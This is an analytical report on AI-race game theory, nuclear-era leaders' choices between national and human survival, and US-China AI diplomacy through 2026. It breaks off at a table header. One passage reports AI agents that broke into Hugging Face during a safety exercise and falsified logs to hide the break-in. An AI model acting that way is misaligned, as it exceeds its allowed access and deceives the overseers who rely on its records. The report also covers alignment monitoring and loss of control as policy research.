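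In these terms, a mutual pause between equal rivals is stable if catastrophe is at least 2.6 times as bad as defeat, while a state will pause alone only if catastrophe is about 9.9 times as bad. Roussel and colleagues do not discuss how much governments care about foreigners, but their model can easily be extended to include this. Suppose that defeat means national destruction, victory means only survival, and the government counts only people now alive. A US-sized state will then keep to a mutual pause if it values a foreigner's life at more than about 0.07 times a citizen's, and will pause alone if it values it at more than about 0.39 times. A state of 1.4 billion people will keep to a mutual pause only above about 0.33, and would not pause alone even if it valued foreigners and citizens equally.

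A government that does not care about foreigners may still hold back if it expects to survive defeat, as in the example of the military leaders. Here it will keep to a mutual pause if it believes defeat is less than about 39 percent as bad as national destruction.

The exact thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold for a mutual pause at W = 1 falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and the threshold for pausing alone falls from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent risk on surveys of AI researchers, but also mention a typical median estimate of about 5 percent for extinction. At 5 percent and σ = 0.1, the threshold for a mutual pause rises to 2.9, because racing is less dangerous. The threshold for pausing alone falls to 5.2, because in this model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

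A bigger problem is that when both states "pause" in the model, one of them still wins the race safely, which sounds more like careful development than a moratorium. If both really stopped, neither would win, and each would get the value it places on the status quo. A state that considers the status quo worse than an even chance of victory or total defeat would be harder to keep in the agreement than the table suggests.

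Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly recognise how bad losing control would be. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and government safety institutes. But C measures only how bad a catastrophe would be, and people who become more worried about AI may think catastrophe is more likely without thinking it would be any worse. The evidence therefore does not show that C has risen, although greater belief in the danger could still favour a pause.

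### A dilemma or a lack of trust

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the usual argument for racing, which is that we would like to stop, but our rivals would then build the technology, and that would be worse. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a *trust dilemma*, each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would. Reliable monitoring could be enough to solve a trust dilemma, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a state would want to race even if it could see that its rival had stopped.

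In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions that they attribute to supporters of a race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states put their own survival first, as realists hold, so that subjection to a rival is as bad for them as extinction.

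In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that building superintelligence would lead to a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because the risk is lower than if it holds back.

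A small amount of concern for foreigners would change that decision. Suppose that Chinese dominance is as bad as national destruction, that loss of control means extinction, and that a Chinese project would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. The United States should then hold back if its loss ratio is above 2.25, and a foreign weight of only about 0.05 is enough to reach that ratio. Such a small weight is enough because the threat from holding back is 20 percent, far below the 99 percent in the example of the military leaders.

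Katzke and Futerman argue, without relying on concern for foreigners, that if superintelligence is powerful enough to justify a race, the race endangers the racers themselves. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack first. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which could end democracy in the country that won.

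Both states would therefore prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0, although their printed table swaps these two figures. With these payoffs, each state does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. The game is a trust dilemma only because these payoffs are assumed. The argument for them is the three dangers, and someone who thinks a state could win quickly and keep control would choose different numbers.

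Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, leave this question open. Their model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for people in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country develops it at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost, c, if either accelerates. If only one country accelerates, the other has a chance x of coming first, which is less than a half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

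(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and x is 0.2. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 24 to it. If the cost is 10, it will accelerate whatever its rival does. If the cost is 40, it will hold back, provided it expects its rival to hold back too.

But a mutual race is stable in this model however great the harm is. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full harm, so a country that slows down only reduces its own chance of coming first. Two governments that feared catastrophe for the whole world's sake could therefore still race, as long as each preferred to win and expected the other to continue.

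Roussel and colleagues find instead that a state should pause alone if the catastrophe would be bad enough. In their model, only the winner's safety level matters. A state that pauses may still win, so it makes the world safer by remaining a careful competitor. But if the danger comes from war, or from any reckless project anywhere, one state's caution may achieve little. The disagreement is about how the technology causes harm, which neither model can settle.

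Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. In the example with a cost of 10, accelerating alone gains a country 14. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, cooperation lasts only if holding back earns at least 14 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 10 percent, a difference of less than 2 per round is enough. Agreements are therefore easier to keep while both sides think AGI is far off, although they may see little need for them at that stage.

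*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Experiments are needed to show how people actually play such games.

If the problem is trust, each state needs a way to check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman cite research on why arms control is rare, which finds that inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that they threaten its security. They think this balance would be easier to strike for superintelligence than for AI in general, because few civilian projects would look like an attempt to build it. *The IAEA Solution* describes another option, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such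 a pact can last without outside enforcement if both sides gain from keeping it.

### The people inside the state

All these models treat each state or team as a single actor with a single set of payoffs. Abraham and colleagues, for example, assume that a government guides the choice of pace and can always speed up development by diverting resources from safety. In practice, the interests of those who decide may differ from the interests of those who bear the risk.

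Katzke and Futerman's point about domestic power implies that winning might be worth far more to a president or the head of a company than to the average citizen, if superintelligence would give its controllers power over everyone else. In Abraham and colleagues' formula, that would mean a higher value of A for the leader, which makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. A leader could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma while the citizens of both countries faced only a problem of trust.

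Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that national policy results from many smaller contests, and that a party trying to hold on to the presidency may favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. Their model cannot represent this because it has only one round. In the longer race that Abraham and colleagues describe, a politician who expects to leave office before AGI arrives has reason to focus mainly on the returns that come before it. If faster development brings more investment and jobs before the next election, that politician will accelerate even if a mutual pause would be better for the country and the rival state would comply with it.

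## What nuclear-age leaders said and did

Researchers who model technological races choose numbers to represent a government's values, but historians have to infer those values from what leaders said and did. Most of the historical evidence concerns nuclear weapons, and it is hard to interpret. A leader may threaten something terrible to deter an enemy without intending to do it, and retired officials tend to recall their own conduct favourably.

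The leaders who risked a full-scale nuclear war were never certain that it would cause extinction. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, lists four ways people have feared nuclear weapons could end the species: igniting the atmosphere, spreading fallout over the whole planet, destroying the ozone layer and causing a "nuclear winter". He thinks all four fears were mistaken, and that nuclear war could kill billions but would leave survivors to repopulate the earth. *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security* takes the darker view that a severe nuclear winter could end advanced civilization for good, which would be an existential catastrophe.

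### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, physicists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the explosion might heat the air so much that its nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton.

Compton later described this as a choice between national defeat and human extinction. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) quotes a 1959 interview in which Compton told the writer Pearl Buck that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Compton had used nearly the same words in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956).

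The numbers in the story are less reliable. In Horgan's version, Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds of disaster were slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives his limit as three in a million, nine times as high. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, those odds amount to roughly 800 or 7,000 expected deaths, very few by the standards of that war. Someone who counted only living people would have accepted much worse odds to avoid a Nazi victory, so if Compton really set such a limit, he was giving extinction special weight.

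Probably no physicist calculated such odds. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculations in a 1946 Los Alamos report, which gave no probability. They compared the energy fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure of the physics, they chose the most dangerous assumption. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they found that the losses always exceeded the gains, so the reaction would die out.

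At the most dangerous temperature, however, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they called for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan prints, notes that this temperature was tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any weapon then under consideration could make the air. Teller still had another group redo the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test.

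Hans Bethe, who in 1942 did the first calculations of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, told Horgan in 1991 that the idea was "absolute nonsense" and had never crossed his mind during the first atomic test. He thought Compton had kept worrying because he never saw the calculations. Bethe had been more cautious soon after the war, when Time reported him telling a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and played down how much concern there had been.

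So Compton may have made the danger sound more dramatic in retrospect, and Bethe may have made it sound sillier. The report was written in 1946, after the test, but Scouras says its calculations had already served to justify going ahead. The scientists evidently took the question seriously enough to check, and went ahead because they believed the answer was no. They did not knowingly accept a real risk of extinction to win the war. Germany had in any case surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test.

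The episode also provides little evidence about governments, since physicists handled the question among themselves. The one story about a head of government comes from Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who is not a trustworthy witness. He wrote in his memoirs that Werner Heisenberg would not promise him that a chain reaction could be controlled, and that Hitler disliked the thought of the earth under his rule becoming a glowing star. Even if his account is true, Hitler would have had reason to dislike that outcome without any concern for outsiders, because it would have destroyed Germany too.

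### The plan for international control

In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

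Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the weapons and destroy their stocks, and only then settle the details of control. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. In December, the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan failed without Soviet agreement.

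President Truman wrote to Baruch that July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. This is close to the trust dilemma in the models, since Truman could have wanted a world without atomic bombs and still refused to disarm first. The Soviet government would have had to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make more.

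The failure is therefore better evidence of distrust than of how either leader weighed the nation against the species. The danger was also much less obvious then than it later became. The United States had only about ten bombs in 1946. In March 1947, Reines was still estimating for Los Alamos how many bombs it would take to contaminate the air (*Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, 1947).

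In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi advised the US government against developing the hydrogen bomb. They called the weapon a danger to humanity as a whole and "an evil thing considered in any light". Truman approved the work three months later. According to a State Department official's later account, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb too and, when told they could, said there was no choice.

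### The war plan of 1961

In the spring of 1961, Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst advising the Pentagon, drafted a question for President Kennedy to send to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The question was how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the US carried out its plan for general war. Ellsberg writes in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he expected the Chiefs to have no answer. They replied within days with a graph that started at 275 million deaths and rose to 325 million after six months.

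Asked about the rest of the world, the planners estimated that American attacks would kill about 100 million more people in Eastern Europe. Fallout might kill up to 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and another 100 million in neutral countries and others near the Soviet bloc, including Finland, Austria, India and Japan. The overall total was around 600 million, or about a fifth of the world's people. It left out deaths from Soviet retaliation. It also left out deaths from fire, which the planners did not try to estimate.

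The expected deaths among allies and neutrals totaled about 200 million, more than the whole population of the United States at the time. Even if the plan had been certain to save every American, a government that counted all 600 million deaths would have thought it worthwhile only if it valued a foreign life at less than about 0.31 of an American one. The plan was not certain to save every American, because some Soviet weapons would probably have got through.

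The plan alone doesn't show that the US government valued a foreigner at less than a third of an American. Its main purpose was to prevent a war, and a threat to destroy Soviet cities might do that. But the fallout would also have killed people in Helsinki and Vienna, and that prospect wouldn't have made anyone in Moscow more afraid of the United States. If the planners had cared much about those deaths, they could have looked for ways to reduce them without weakening deterrence much.

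They may never have asked. John Rubel, a Pentagon official, attended a briefing on the plan in December 1960. Rubel recalled that when someone asked what would happen if China were not in the war, General Thomas Power replied that sparing China was possible but would "really screw up the plan". David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, then objected that killing hundreds of millions of Chinese in a war that might not be theirs was not the American way. Rubel wrote this down decades later, so the wording may be his own.

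The Kennedy administration revised the plan so that a president could hold back attacks on China and Eastern Europe. This suggests that the first version reflected the military's habit of trying to destroy as many targets as possible at least as much as it reflected Kennedy's considered values.

### Castro and Khrushchev

On 26 October 1962, with Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, Fidel Castro wrote to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within one to three days. If the Americans invaded, he argued, the Soviet Union must not give them the chance to strike first with nuclear weapons. He wrote that an invasion would be the moment to remove that danger forever, however terrible the solution.

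Khrushchev replied on 30 October, two days after agreeing to withdraw the missiles. He thought Castro was proposing a nuclear first strike and told him that this would have started a thermonuclear world war. He said the United States would have suffered enormous losses, but so would the Soviet Union and its allies, and Cuba would have burned first. "We struggle against imperialism," he wrote, "not in order to die". Castro answered that he had meant a strike only in response to an invasion, and that the Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them.

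These letters are better evidence than most public statements because the two men wrote privately and Cuba did not publish the exchange until 1990. Castro expected Cuba to be destroyed and urged the Soviet Union to protect itself and defeat their common enemy, so he does not fit the picture of a leader who puts his own nation above humanity. His loyalty to an international political cause seems to have made him more willing to risk a world war. In 2010 he told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that it had not been worth it.

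Khrushchev's reply to Castro is also hard to classify. Besides the enemy's losses, he listed only those of his own side, and these were reason enough to stop. A few days earlier, he had warned Kennedy in a letter against dooming the whole world to thermonuclear war. He may have cared about the whole world and chosen an argument that would persuade Castro, or cared about his own side and chosen one that would persuade Kennedy.

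Kennedy ran a large risk too. Scouras reports that Kennedy later put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. His adviser McGeorge Bundy, looking back 26 years later, put the risk at no more than one in a hundred, less than a thirtieth of Kennedy's estimate. The United States did not face certain destruction if the missiles stayed. If Kennedy's figure reflects what he believed at the time, he was willing to accept a large risk of a global catastrophe to avoid a much smaller loss. If Bundy's is closer, Kennedy's conduct looks much less reckless.

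### A world without Russia

In a documentary released in March 2018, Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use nuclear weapons only after its warning system had detected a missile attack on its territory. He conceded that this would be a global catastrophe but asked, as a Russian citizen and head of state, why we would need a world without Russia in it.

No other leader has stated the ranking so plainly. Putin implied that nothing of value would remain once Russia's people, less than 2 percent of the world's population, were gone. That is a loss ratio of about 1 on the scale used earlier.

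A leader who cared about everyone might say the same thing. As Schell noted, firing back cannot save a destroyed country. An enemy who believes that its victim cares about the rest of humanity may therefore doubt that the victim would retaliate, and be less afraid to attack. So a leader who wants to deter an attack has good reason to seem indifferent to the world's survival, whether he is or not. Putin was also describing retaliation after an attack, so his remark is weak evidence of whether he would start a nuclear war to avoid losing a conventional one.

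Some officials have admitted that their public threats and private intentions differed. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, wrote in 1983 that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that he believed they had agreed. NATO's policy throughout that period was to threaten first use. Denis Healey, who as British defence secretary might have had to decide whether to retaliate if the prime minister were dead, said long afterwards that he would not have done so. Both men gave these accounts when they no longer had to deter an enemy but still had reputations to protect, so the accounts may flatter them.

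A government's threats alone don't show how much it cares about outsiders. Private letters are better evidence, as are concessions that hurt a leader at home or abroad. Khrushchev, for example, withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba even though doing so was humiliating.

### Why "humanity's security" rarely wins

Some scholars explain these cases by looking at how leaders and experts talk about danger. In *securitisation*, a speaker claims that something threatens the survival of something valuable, such as the nation, and asks an audience to accept exceptional measures that the normal rules would forbid. Barry Buzan and colleagues, quoted in E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*, describe it as a move that takes politics "beyond the established rules of the game". Securitisation succeeds if the audience accepts the claim, whether or not the danger is real.

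Scholars use the term *macrosecuritisation* when the thing to be protected is larger than a nation, such as humanity. Baruch attempted it in 1946, as did Fermi and Rabi in 1949. Nathan Sears, a political scientist, thought policy should attempt it routinely. In *Existential security* (2020), he proposed a framework that puts humanity's survival first and covers any man-made threat that could cause the collapse of civilization or worse.

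Sears then asked why great powers so rarely act on such appeals. Global Policy's *Two meetings* recalls that he presented his finished theory of "macrosecuritisation failure" at a conference in Montréal on the last day of his life. Broadly, he held that the great powers have to agree that a threat endangers everyone, and that this agreement breaks down when each treats the same technology as a matter of national security. Both kinds of appeal use the language of survival, but seeing the bomb as a threat to humanity is a reason for governments to give it up together, while seeing the enemy's bomb as a threat to the nation is a reason for each government to build more of its own.

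This describes Truman's choices well but doesn't fully explain why the national appeal usually wins. Sears points to rivalry between states, while Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, point to assumptions about time. They argue that the system of sovereign states rests on the assumption that history will go on indefinitely. A warning that humanity might run out of time therefore challenges the system itself, and policymakers tend to reinterpret the danger as something humanity can live with forever. They find this pattern in both the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992.

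### How the weapons became permanent

Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to explain why states kept the bomb after its dangers became plain. Rendall argues that people disagree about how dangerous a technology is when it is new, and by the time they agree, so much depends on it that giving it up is hard. In 1945 many scientists and some politicians wanted international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was widely recognised, states had built alliances and armed forces around the weapons.

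Nuclear weapons are also tempting to keep because many people believe they make major wars rarer, although a war would be far worse if deterrence ever failed. Scouras mentions an estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman whose upper end is a 2 in 1,000 chance per year that a crisis like the Cuban one will lead to nuclear use. At that rate, the risk is about 0.8 percent over a four-year presidential term, 18 percent over a century, and 63 percent over five centuries. Any one president who relies on deterrence will probably leave office without such a crisis leading to nuclear use, but if the rate stays the same, one of their successors will eventually face it.

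Rendall therefore considers nuclear weapons a bad gamble for all generations together, though possibly a good one for each generation separately. The people now alive get most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries and on people not yet born. Both causes, neglecting outsiders and neglecting the future, contribute here.

Rendall does not think that citizens make this calculation coldly. Many of them believe that a nuclear war could well kill them, but they see it as a distant problem they can do nothing about. His earlier article, *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022), likewise drew on research into how people perceive risk to argue that psychological biases help explain why each government leaves the problem to the next. He suspects that cooling the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere could similarly become locked in,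 and possibly artificial intelligence too.

The argument depends on the alternative. If disarmament made large conventional wars more common, future generations would suffer from that too. Scouras points out that nobody knows whether cutting arsenals reduces the overall risk, because smaller arsenals might make nuclear war less destructive but more likely. That uncertainty doesn't justify relying on deterrence forever, though, because even a small yearly chance of failure, if it never falls, makes eventual failure almost certain.

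### Who speaks for humanity

Others doubt that governments should try to securitise humanity's survival. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears with making explicit what others who study existential risk had left vague, but they worry about who would use the idea. "Humanity" cannot speak for itself, so somebody has to decide what threatens it and which emergency measures to take. They fear that a global security elite would make these decisions, and that the interests of the strongest states would be treated as everyone's.

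Skeptics have three reasons to distrust appeals to the security of humanity. Empires and intervening powers have often justified violence in the name of humanity or civilization, and have sometimes excluded people from those they counted as human or civilized. Speaking of humanity as one vulnerable population also hides how unequally people cause extreme risks and suffer from them. Finally, the language of security developed around the nation-state, particularly in the United States from about 1940, so applying it to the whole planet may carry over states' habits of secrecy and emergency rule.

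Hobson and Corry add that a threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk may be remote and uncertain, and there is no obvious limit to the number of risks someone could invoke. If governments are allowed to take exceptional measures against anything that might one day end civilization, they may always have a reason to take them. Hobson and Corry's example is a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which they read as leading to worldwide surveillance to stop individuals from using destructive technologies.

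Soviet officials could have made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan. The plan appealed to the fate of mankind, but it would have left the United States with atomic bombs until the last stage. The complaint does not make the bomb less dangerous, though, and a plan that serves the powerful can also protect everyone else. The complaint is a good reason to ask who would control the inspectors, but a weaker reason to have no inspectors. Hobson and Corry's short commentary does not say, or set out to say, what should protect people from these dangers if the language of security is unsuitable.

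### Two cases of restraint

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of US stocks and limited research to defence. He said publicly that such weapons could cause global epidemics and harm the health of future generations, and that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". On its face, the US gave up a weapon for the sake of everyone, including people not yet born, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

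Nixon also had national reasons for renouncing biological weapons. Jonathan Tucker describes in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) how officials doubted that the weapons had much military use, since the United States could deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Poorer countries might want them as a cheap substitute for the bomb, so a norm against them favoured a country that already had one. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". Concern for humanity may have contributed to the decision, but Nixon might have made the same decision without it.

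The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, as Boris Yeltsin admitted twenty years later. Its leaders apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States risked little by being careful because it had another deterrent, so its case is a poor guide to what governments do when they believe restraint might lose them a war.

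The evidence about nuclear winter is more mixed. In 1983, Carl Sagan and colleagues published research suggesting that soot and dust from burning cities would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Ronald Reagan mentioned the idea in a 1985 interview, recalling that volcanic eruptions in the 19th century had brought snow in July. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the American and Soviet models had been a great stimulus to act. The Soviet stockpile peaked in about 1986, and the two countries agreed the following year to abolish a whole class of missiles.

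There are good reasons to doubt that the nuclear winter research made much difference. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years before he heard of it. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the findings did not require a change of policy, and it used them to argue for missile defence. By 1986, other climate scientists had concluded that the cooling would be milder than Sagan's group first suggested, but the main treaties came later. Gorbachev also had economic reasons to end the arms race, which was costly for an already weak economy, and he gave his account long after the event. Even if his account is true, it shows little about his concern for foreigners, because a nuclear winter would have starved Soviet citizens too.

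## Government decisions in the competition over advanced AI

The only public evidence of whether governments consider losing the lead in advanced AI as bad as losing control of it comes from their statements and a few decisions. No private records comparable to Khrushchev's and Castro's letters are public yet. The United States and China matter most because their companies build the most capable systems.

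### Declarations and a voluntary accord

Both governments acknowledged the danger in November 2023, when they and more than two dozen others endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused them or failed to control them. It did not mention extinction or commit any government to limit development.

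A year later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this as an example of the American belief that a race has begun. But the commission does not make policy, and private companies still build the leading American systems. That same month, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls this the most significant result of official talks that had otherwise achieved little.

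In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for AI and proposed an international organisation to help countries develop and regulate it together. InfoCom's *Παγκόσμιο σχέδιο δράσης για την AI από την Κίνα* (2025) reports that he called for weighing progress against security risks and warned that AI must not become an "exclusive game" for a few countries or companies. He also complained about the supply of advanced chips. The United States restricts their export to China. The Trump administration published its own plan, *Winning the Race*, the same month.

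In September 2026, Trump played down calls to slow AI development. He proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and insisted that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so. Two weeks later, he and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord that Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It is voluntary and has four layers:

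1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord also acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single method for testing models. Companies are supposed to fix the problems they find, but the accord's four layers set no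 level of danger at which they would have to stop.

Rendall and his co-authors write that the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. The accord names alignment as something to monitor, but this is only weak evidence against their claim because the signatories did not have to give up any of their lead.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The last official dialogue had taken place more than two years earlier (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). At first, only China formally announced the new dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

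In Washington in late September, the US and Chinese leaders also agreed on a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes one event of the kind that might trigger a warning. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to tell each other about. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

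The Americans call these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump's officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. An executive order of 29 September directed agencies to use the term this way where legally possible and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. So the name is no evidence that the two governments are discussing AI far more capable than people. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

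The two governments had planned another exchange on AI by November. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The leaders then discussed AI in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether their officials also held a separate session.

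Bessent announced the main result the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any" military decision the technology makes, then made the much narrower promise that no "major" operation should begin without a person involved. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called on both countries to keep AI "under human control", without mentioning weapons. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

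Competition continued throughout, and three days before the meeting the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. At the summit, Trump called AI almost entirely good, urged care with its bad elements, and rejected any global regulation that might restrain it (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). He said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

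### Whether China is racing

American officials justify developing AI quickly by pointing to China, so it matters whether China is trying to build superintelligence first. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that it is. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest a rush to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that the idea of such a race comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies that would benefit if the government believed in the race.

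Chinese public discussion of the risks is at least compatible with this view. According to *China US launch AI dialogue*, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Before the May summit, the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* listed AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge China shares with the United States.

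This evidence doesn't show what China's leaders want, since a government racing in secret could say the same things. China also has a selfish reason to call for international rules, because rules that slow everyone down hurt the country in the lead most. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to China's public behaviour and warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe that the United States is already racing.

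### The case for staying ahead

People who want the United States to keep its lead can also care about the risk of losing control of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could give up part of its lead to make its systems safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. If a less careful country were ahead, nobody else could slow it down. Bessent makes a narrower version of this argument when he says that American labs at the frontier are the best defence against cyberattacks using Chinese models.

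*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why falling behind might be so dangerous by distinguishing two kinds of military advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could find their submarines and mobile missile launchers or shoot down their missiles, leaving those adversaries at its mercy. The paper compares such a country to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Most of central Mexico's people died in the century after that conquest, mainly from disease, so the comparison suggests that defeat would be close to national destruction.

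The harm to a country from coming second therefore depends heavily on whether nuclear deterrence would survive. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and his co-authors cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, the country that came second would face something more like subnuclear dominance and would probably lose influence and money rather than most of its people.

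Another difficulty is that a government has to be willing to give up some of its lead. Aschenbrenner assumes that the United States would, but so far the administration has treated the lead as something to protect. His plan also carries two dangers that Katzke and Futerman raised: China might attack first, and a winning government might turn its power on its own citizens.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a race led by the US government with three alternatives and rates each one. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think the present course is likely to lead to extinction, so their ratings are the judgments of committed critics of that course.

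| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as lasting tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
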